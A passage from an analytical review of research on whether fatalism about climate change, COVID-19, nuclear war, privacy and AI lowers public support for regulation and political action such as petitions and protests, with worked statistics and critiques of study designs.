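Another condition told people about the effectiveness of collective action, which is close to the opposite of fatalism. It raised policy support among people with moderate to high belief in climate change and did little for sceptics. This fits the theory that efficacy matters mainly to people who see a danger. But even the condition that raised policy support most, writing a letter to someone in a future generation, added only 2.6 points out of 100. None of the 11 conditions told people that climate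 change was unstoppable, so the experiment can't show how much a fatalistic message would lower support.

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, an experiment by Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), American parents received either a factual report on two possible climate futures or AI-written letters describing life in each. Some of the letters appeared to come from the parent's own child in 2050. The letters made the good future seem less likely, but they had no detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies or on donations to a tree-planting charity.

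The good future was one in which most of the public supported the climate policies. Parents who thought it unlikely were doubting other people's willingness to act, which was associated with slightly more support in the 2013 survey. The result is what we would expect from that survey, but it is weak evidence about fatalism. It is also flawed because Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 parents who had opened both futures (659 who received the report, and 515 and 480 who received the two kinds of letter). If the letters discouraged particular kinds of parent from opening both, the groups were no longer comparable.

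Two newer experiments could provide more evidence. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered a plan to show thousands of Americans scientific projections of climate damage, in some cases alongside projections of continued economic growth. They predicted that the growth projections would reduce support for drastic policies such as bans on fossil fuels. Their experiment varies how bad the future looks, but not whether people can change it. The second experiment, planned for spring 2026, comes closer to testing fatalism. Participants were to read one of three texts: one saying that human psychology makes inaction on climate change inevitable, one about successful climate campaigns, or one on an unrelated topic. The researchers planned to measure both fatalism and policy support afterwards.

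### An experiment that made people more fatalistic

*Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hayes and Clerk, 2021) compared the effects of a fatalistic message and a more hopeful one, which the AI experiments have not done. Hayes and Clerk recruited Americans online on 27 March 2020, when lockdowns were new, and had 851 participants in three groups after exclusions. Two groups read opinion pieces that opened with the same paragraph, which called the virus an invisible killer. One piece then argued that the virus was unstoppable and that society should let it run its course. The other argued that social distancing worked, citing China and South Korea, and would buy time for a vaccine. The third group read nothing.

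Participants then rated 16 statements about fatalism, such as "There is no effective way to stop covid-19 from spreading", and 11 about whether they would keep their distance, stay isolated and support lockdowns.

| Compared with reading nothing | Change in fatalism (standard deviations) | Change in support for containing the virus (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalistic article | +0.17 | 0.00 |
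| Optimistic article | −0.22 | +0.21 |

Across all participants, fatalism and support had a correlation of −0.78, far stronger than any in the climate or AI surveys. However, the article that made people more fatalistic did not make them less supportive, so the correlation alone does not settle whether fatalism lowers support.

Part of the correlation comes from overlap between the questions. The fatalism scale included "Social distancing is NOT a good way to fight covid-19", and the support scale asked whether people planned to practise social distancing. Anyone who disliked distancing would score high on the fatalism question and low on the support question, whether or not they thought the virus was unstoppable. A survey about AI would have the same problem if it measured fatalism with "AI laws are a waste of time" and then asked whether people supported AI laws.

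Hayes and Clerk suggest that the fatalistic article made some people fatalistic and less supportive, while others reacted against it and became more supportive. Their mediation analysis estimates a drop of 0.13 points through fatalism and an equal rise by another route. However, as in the Oxford study, the link between fatalism and support may not be causal, in which case there was no drop for the rise to offset. The 95% interval for the drop also just included zero, and Hayes and Clerk found no trait that distinguished people who reacted against the article.

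The experiment was also too small to rule out a harmful effect. If the whole correlation were causal, raising fatalism by 0.17 standard deviations would lower support by 0.78 × 0.17 = 0.13. With about 280 people in each group, the 95% interval around the observed effect of zero is roughly −0.17 to +0.17, which includes a drop of 0.13.

The optimistic article is better evidence that these beliefs matter, because it reduced fatalism and increased support. But it also praised the togetherness of distancing, and its author promised to do his part, so something other than reduced fatalism may have persuaded people. Comparison with the group that read nothing shows that the optimistic article accounts for the entire gap in support between the two articles.

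### Nuclear war and the freeze

In the early 1980s, American campaigners proposed a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it in 1982. *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1987) reviewed research on what ordinary Americans believed, felt and did about the threat. Most supported a mutual freeze, but most did nothing to bring one about.

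Tyler and McGraw (1983), in *The Threat of Nuclear War*, found that antinuclear activists tended to think war was preventable and that citizens could help prevent it. Survivalists, who prepared to live through a war, were more inclined to think it could be survived than prevented. So some people who doubted that war could be prevented still tried to limit its effects. People who call AI unstoppable may do the same when they ask for compensation or support for workers.

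The evidence linking activism to the belief that war is preventable is correlational, and joining a campaign may have produced that belief, much as the climate marchers became hopeful when they saw the crowd. The evidence also concerns action more than policy support. Wolf, Gregory and Stephan (1986), who applied protection motivation theory to nuclear war, likewise tried to predict whether people intended to take part in antinuclear activities. The high support for a freeze shows that people can want a policy without acting to get it. It doesn't show that people who thought war unpreventable wanted a freeze as much as everyone else, because overall totals, like those in the AI polls, don't show how individuals' answers to two questions are related.

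### Resignation about privacy

In privacy research, "resignation" has a specific meaning. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, use it for people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argue that companies encourage this feeling. Critics of the AI industry similarly say that companies gain from talk of inevitability. People who are resigned in this sense may not have stopped trying, and may believe that a law would solve the problem.

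In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) measured resignation about privacy in a survey of about 1,500 American internet users. Of these, 84% agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% agreed that they had come to accept that they had little control. The researchers counted the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned.

The published overlap between the two answers lets us compare people who felt powerless with people who didn't. Of every 100 respondents, 65 accepted that they had little control, and 58 of those (89%) wanted control. Of the other 35, 26 (74%) wanted it. People who felt powerless were therefore about 15 percentage points more likely to want control. Some of this gap may come from people who agree with every statement. Even so, there is no sign that accepting a lack of control made people stop wanting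 it.

People who want control over their data do not necessarily want a law, but one survey asked about legislation directly. In *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) report that about eight in ten Americans said they had little control over what marketers could learn about them, and about eight in ten thought it urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal information. At least about six in ten must therefore have held both views, which is at least about three quarters of those who felt they had little control.

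The privacy evidence is the closest match to the AI polls, in which people distrust companies, feel personally powerless and want Congress to act. But it concerns self-efficacy, people's belief in their own ability to make a difference. A fatalist about privacy would expect companies to keep harvesting everyone's data even under a strict privacy law, and none of these questions covered that belief.

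### Which results carry over to AI

The fields disagree about what fatalism does partly because researchers measured different beliefs.

| Danger | Belief | Policy support | Action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | It is unstoppable, too late or in nature's hands | Lower | Lower | Surveys comparing individuals |
| COVID-19 | Nothing can stop the virus | Lower in the survey data, unchanged by a fatalistic article | Measured together with support | Survey and experiment |
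| Nuclear war | Citizens can't prevent it | High overall | Lower | Surveys, mostly about activism |
| Privacy | I have little control | High, even among people who feel powerless | Not compared | Survey totals and their overlap |

Only the climate and COVID-19 studies measured something close to fatalism as defined here, so only their results might predict how fatalists about AI answer polls. Whether they do depends on how similar AI is to those dangers.

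#### Partisan sorting

Beliefs about whether climate change can be stopped differ greatly by party. In YouGov's December 2025 poll, *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, 61% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought drastic changes could still prevent the worst effects. Some of the other Republicans presumably thought there was nothing to prevent, which isn't fatalism. Still, comparing people who think climate change can be stopped with people who don't largely means comparing Democrats with Republicans.

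The parties are closer on AI than on climate, and were only five points apart on AI safety rules in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll. Suppose that being a Republican correlates at 0.3 with fatalism about both climate change and AI, and that each standard deviation of Republican partisanship lowers support by 0.5 standard deviations for climate policy but by 0.1 for AI rules. Party alone would then create a correlation of −0.15 between fatalism and support for climate policy, but only −0.03 between fatalism and support for AI rules. The climate figures therefore probably overstate the link between fatalism and support for AI rules. They may become a better guide if AI divides the parties more, as a temporary ban already does.

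#### Familiarity

Americans have argued about climate change for decades, and many now hold a consistent set of views on it. Someone who has just started thinking about AI may say that nobody can stop it, but may not have considered what that implies for regulation. If so, fatalism about AI would be only weakly related to support for regulation, and the relationship would be stronger once people had thought about both.

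Learning about a problem can also make people more pessimistic. *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* followed a panel of citizens who tended to become more pessimistic as they learned about the difficulties of cutting emissions to net zero. The researchers suspect that the cause was distrust of the state, combined with a recognition that only the state could achieve net zero, but the panel was too small to test this explanation. People who learn about AI regulation may become more pessimistic for the same reason, since it also depends on governments they distrust.

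The COVID-19 results suggest that a new danger is no easier to experiment on, even though people have had less time to form fixed opinions about it. The virus had dominated the news for only a few weeks, yet an article written to make people fatalistic shifted their fatalism by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

#### What individuals can do themselves

People who stayed at home during the pandemic helped to contain it, and people who cut their own emissions help to limit climate change, though to a much smaller degree. Fatalism can make such behaviour feel pointless, and researchers can observe people giving it up. There is hardly anything comparable that an ordinary person can do about dangerous AI. She can stop using chatbots, but that won't stop a company from training a more powerful system.

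The findings on personal behaviour, including half of Mayer and Smith's, therefore have little bearing on AI. Proxy efficacy, the belief that governments and others who act on our behalf will succeed, matters more. People who can do nothing themselves may want a law more because of that, as the privacy surveys suggest, unless they think the law would fail too.

#### A concrete policy

The freeze was a specific proposal that would have bound both superpowers, which answered the objection that the other side would keep building weapons. Support for it is therefore a better guide to support for an AI treaty that includes China than to support for a pause by the United States alone.

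The 2013 climate survey also covered specific policies, but it averaged support across them. One was a tax rebate for people who buy solar panels or efficient cars. A fatalist might like the rebate because it saves her money, but rules on carbon dioxide offer her much less. If fatalism reduced support for the rules but not for the rebate, the average would understate its effect on support for the rules. Even so, the survey is a better guide to support for specific AI rules than to answers about whether AI "requires regulation", because that question names no policy.

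## From survey support to political action

In the early 1980s most Americans wanted a nuclear freeze, but most did nothing to bring one about. Fatalism about AI could similarly keep people who support regulation from acting, without lowering support in polls. Politicians who rely more on mail from constituents than on polls would then underestimate how many people want regulation.

### What action requires

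Unlike answering a survey question, writing to a legislator takes time and some idea of what to ask for, so it requires self-efficacy. One letter achieves very little, so the writer also needs collective efficacy, the belief that enough letters together could lead to a law.

The earlier formula for supporting a law extends to action. Let V be what the law is worth to a person, which is (p − q) × H + B − C. She says yes to a pollster if V is above zero. Let Δ be the amount by which her own effort raises the law's chance of passing, S the satisfaction she gets from taking part whatever the outcome, and K the cost to her in time and money. She acts if

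Δ × V + S > K.

Suppose a supporter would give 2,000 hours of her time to see a law pass, and thinks 10,000 letters would raise its chances by five percentage points. Her letter then raises the law's chances by 0.05 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000005, which is worth 0.01 hours to her, or 36 seconds. If the letter takes an hour, she will write it only if she gets something else out of it, such as the feeling of having done her duty.

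The first term is already close to zero for her, so fatalism can't reduce it much. To discourage her, fatalism would have to reduce S by making participation feel foolish. But someone who gives full weight to the lives of strangers might value the law at two million hours, which would make the same letter worth ten hours to her. Fatalism would affect this second kind of activist most, because it removes her main reason for writing.

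A little satisfaction is enough to make an angry fatalist tell a pollster that she supports AI regulation, but joining a march takes much more time. Inaction among supporters isn't evidence of fatalism, though, because people who merely doubt that campaigners can win will also express support and stay at home.

Most people don't calculate like this. Many probably ask whether "we" could win rather than what their own letter would add. If so, collective efficacy matters more than the formula implies. Confidence about the technology may matter too. *Beyond the machine*, a study of public trust in AI, suggests that low "AI self-efficacy" may go with political detachment, though the term seems to refer to how well people think they understand AI, not how much political influence they think they have.

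### Wanting intervention and signing a petition

In autumn 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy for a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions on the subject. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% signed one on Change.org.

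So about one in 14 of those who said they would sign actually did. This casts doubt on research that measures political action by asking about intentions. In the 2013 climate survey, fatalistic doubt was linked about as strongly to policy support as to political intentions, but its link to people's actions could have been stronger or weaker.

Hopelessness is only one possible reason for not signing. The polling company let the researchers show the Change.org link only at the end of the survey, when many participants presumably wanted to finish. Signing also meant visiting another site and adding one's name to a public petition. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition beforehand so that people would worry less about being identified.

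Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, uses the term "mobilization gap" for the failure to turn concern about AI into participation. The term appears in its Manifund proposal to donors, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, which cites the absence of mass demonstrations and the limited pressure on policymakers.

Fatalism can't explain much of this gap. Suppose a fifth of the public are fatalists and none of them sign. The 3% of the public who sign would then be 3.75% of the non-fatalists. If fatalists signed at the same rate, the total would rise from 3% to 3.75%. Even if half the public were fatalists, it would rise only to 6%, far below the 64% who want intervention.

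A shortage of organisations to join may explain more than fatalism does about why people who support AI regulation don't take political action. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, describe a civil society response to AI that is small, based mostly in the Global North, and split between campaigners focused on present harms and those focused on extinction. They also want campaigners to challenge the narrative that technology is inevitable. That might help, but people who no longer think AI is inevitable still need an organisation to join.

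The gap between support and action also differs across studies with different methods. Social Change Lab later ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about AI's harms. By the end, over a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The trial and the three-country survey differ in too many ways to say why their rates are so far apart, but the British result makes it hard to argue that the public is too resigned to sign a petition.

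Testing whether fatalism reduces action requires a larger experiment when fewer people normally sign. If 3% normally sign, an experiment needs about 3,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 2%. If 24% normally sign, it needs about 390 per group for the same chance of detecting a proportionally equal drop, to 16%.

### When politicians talk about AI

Battiston and colleagues also tested what happens when politicians raise AI as an issue. They randomly assigned participants to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

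| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene (percentage points) | Change in share willing to sign any petition (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Nearly all of the balanced statement's effect on willingness to sign petitions came from one of the three, which asked for policies to promote AI. Willingness to sign that petition fell by 3.4 points, but readers were not clearly less willing to sign the petitions that asked for protection. So although support and action seem to move in opposite directions, this does not clearly show that the statement convinced people of a problem and discouraged them from doing anything about it. The paper's title says that politicising AI reduces "mobilization potential", but for people who want AI restrained, only the optimistic statement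 clearly did so, lowering willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points.

The pessimistic statement is more relevant to doom messages. It raised demand for intervention more than any other statement did, but willingness to sign a petition stayed roughly the same. Alarm may therefore increase support without increasing action. However, the statement did not make readers give up, and it wasn't fatalistic, because it ended with a politician promising to act. Some readers may have thought a petition was unnecessary because politicians were already dealing with the problem.

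These effects are on what people said they would sign, because the researchers could not match Change.org signatures to the statements people had read. The effects on policy preferences had disappeared when the researchers resurveyed 2,991 participants about two months later. In that follow-up, about half said they had taken or would take political action on the subject, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues.

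Battiston and colleagues use the experiment to explain why parties say so little about AI. Parties look for issues that divide voters and mobilize their own supporters, and the statements tested in the experiment did neither. Among people willing to sign something, the optimistic and balanced statements increased the share who chose the balanced petition. Politicians also can't yet tell which of their voters will gain from AI and which will lose. It therefore makes sense for each party to keep quiet, but the researchers worry that voters whose demands go unanswered will become apathetic. If they are right, political silence could make people resigned, and anyone who surveyed countries with weak AI laws and found resigned people might mistake a result of inaction for its cause.

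The explanation fits 2024 better than 2026. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a five-country survey from June 2025 in which AI ranked low among public concerns, below war, climate change and unemployment. Since then, the share of Americans who place AI among the five issues politicians should focus on has tripled, according to Navigator Research's polls.

### Fear for jobs and withdrawal from politics

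Europeans who thought AI replaces more work than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, according to *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026). The researchers analysed survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 countries, and the association held after they controlled for demographic, political and technology-related factors. The data come from 2021, before ChatGPT, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. The average answer on whether AI replaces or creates more work was 3.16 on a five-point scale, slightly to the pessimistic side of neutral.

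The researchers then ran preregistered experiments with representative samples of 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants read either that AI would replace human labour or that it would create jobs. Those who read that it would replace labour reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments. Because the experiments compared a gloomy scenario with a cheerful one, they can't show whether the first discouraged people or the second encouraged them. ScienceBlog calls the effect "very large" but gives no figure, so the effect can't be compared with the three-point changes in the petition experiment.

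The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that the study did not examine the psychological mechanisms behind its results, so we don't know why these participants withdrew. They may have felt that they had no control over AI. They might equally have blamed politicians for letting companies replace workers, and lost interest in a system that they thought served other people.

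Granulo suggests telling people that AI's course is not predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it. This message would counter fatalism and may well increase engagement. However, the experiments varied the predicted effect of AI on jobs, not whether anyone could change it. A reader can believe that AI will create plenty of jobs and still think nobody is directing its development.

The petition experiment gives some reason to doubt that pessimism about jobs always reduces engagement. The optimistic statement made people less willing to sign the petition, and the pessimistic one had no detectable effect. This result may differ from the finding on engagement with AI developments because the pessimistic politician proposed a policy to protect workers, which gave readers something to support. It may also differ because a petition asks for one specific action, whereas engaging with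 AI developments can mean many things, including reading about them.

The belief that AI takes jobs can also go with more support for regulation. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents expected AI to reduce employment and wages, harm consumers and benefit only firms. These respondents tended to favour taxing and regulating AI and slowing its adoption. Since the other study linked the belief about jobs to less engagement, the two results together are close to what we would expect if pessimism reduces action without reducing support. But the studies questioned different people, and neither result concerns the belief that nothing can be done.

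### Why extinction came last in a message test

Campaigners have tried to find out which AI risks would move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a survey that the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State ran on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so a typical respondent saw every message three or four times.

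Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and people were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test was meant to show which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but it didn't require participants to do either. It also only compared messages with one another, so some theme had to rank last even if all 18 messages, or none, would lead people to contact their representatives. Without a control group that saw no messages, the scores can't show whether the extinction messages reduced anyone's willingness to act.

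Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled the mental health theme's average down from about zero. The three organisations want the public to demand regulation, but a ranking of messages can't establish their conclusion that campaigning on everyday concerns "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change".

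Some campaigners say that extinction messages are weak because they leave people feeling powerless. The paper offers three other explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. None of these was tested, but the ranking gives some evidence about each.

- Avoidance of death is hard to reconcile with the scores for other themes. Focus groups associated AI's danger to children with the suicides of teenagers, and weapons of mass destruction kill on a huge scale, yet both themes did better than extinction.
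- Powerlessness has a similar problem. Respondents in the underlying research saw technological change in general as something that happens to them, which should have weakened the messages about jobs as well.
- Disbelief fits better. According to polls that the paper cites, the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely, and people have little reason to act against a danger they don't expect.
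- Distance fits too, since many people know someone who has lost a job and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Underestimating exponential growth would add to both disbelief and distance, because it makes advanced AI seem further away.

Disbelief and distance are therefore simpler explanations than powerlessness, but powerlessness could still contribute. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same extinction message and adding a sentence for half of them about how people could prevent extinction. If the added sentence made no difference, powerlessness would be an unlikely explanation.

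The focus groups also raise doubts about job loss, the theme that did best. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought retraining was up to them. A message can evidently be compelling without giving people a reason to write to anyone. In Social Change Lab's British trial, extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index of willingness to act, but job loss, at 58, trailed environmental harm, at 100.

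### Alarm that leads to action

Some people treat alarm as a reason to organise. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the computer scientist Erik Hoel, who argued in 2023 that activism was the right response to climate change in 1970, even though nobody had a foolproof plan. He recommended that people worried about AI copy what worked for climate activists, which he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". On this view, a sense that time is running out should increase action, which is possible as long as people believe there is still time to act.

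The audience groups in the Seismic Foundation's research seem to support Hoel. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), and an algorithm sorted them into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and the world. One group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, would number about 20 million people across the five countries. They are acutely worried about AI's risks and join protests and other civic actions much more often than the average citizen. They also use AI heavily and trust it more than most people do, so their worry doesn't come from a general dislike of technology.

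The researchers picked out the Tech-Positive Urbanites and another group, the World Guardians, partly because their members were both concerned about AI and inclined to take civic action, so the overlap is not evidence that one trait leads to the other. Tech-Positive Urbanites also tend to be highly educated and to follow the news closely, which could explain both their concern and their civic action. Their protests may not have been about AI.

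The kind of alarm people feel may also affect whether they act. In Social Change Lab's trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Anger usually requires someone to blame, and blaming a company for a danger implies that it could have acted differently. This is hard to reconcile with believing that the danger was inevitable, though a person can be furious with a company for making something that nobody can now stop.

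No published survey of people who have joined AI protests or contacted representatives about AI appears to have asked whether they thought dangerous AI could be prevented. An ordinary poll would probably include too few of these people to answer the question. If 1% of adults had joined an AI protest, a poll of 2,000 adults would include about 20 of them.

Researchers could instead survey people at a march and compare their answers with a national poll. If 20% of the public but only 5% of marchers are fatalists, then fatalists march at a quarter of the average rate (5 ÷ 20) and everyone else at about 1.19 times the average rate (95 ÷ 80), so non-fatalists are nearly five times as likely to march. Limiting both samples to people who say they want AI regulated would show whether fatalists who support regulation are less likely to march than other supporters. Marching can make people more hopeful,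 as it did for some climate marchers, so the best time to ask about fatalism is when people first sign up.
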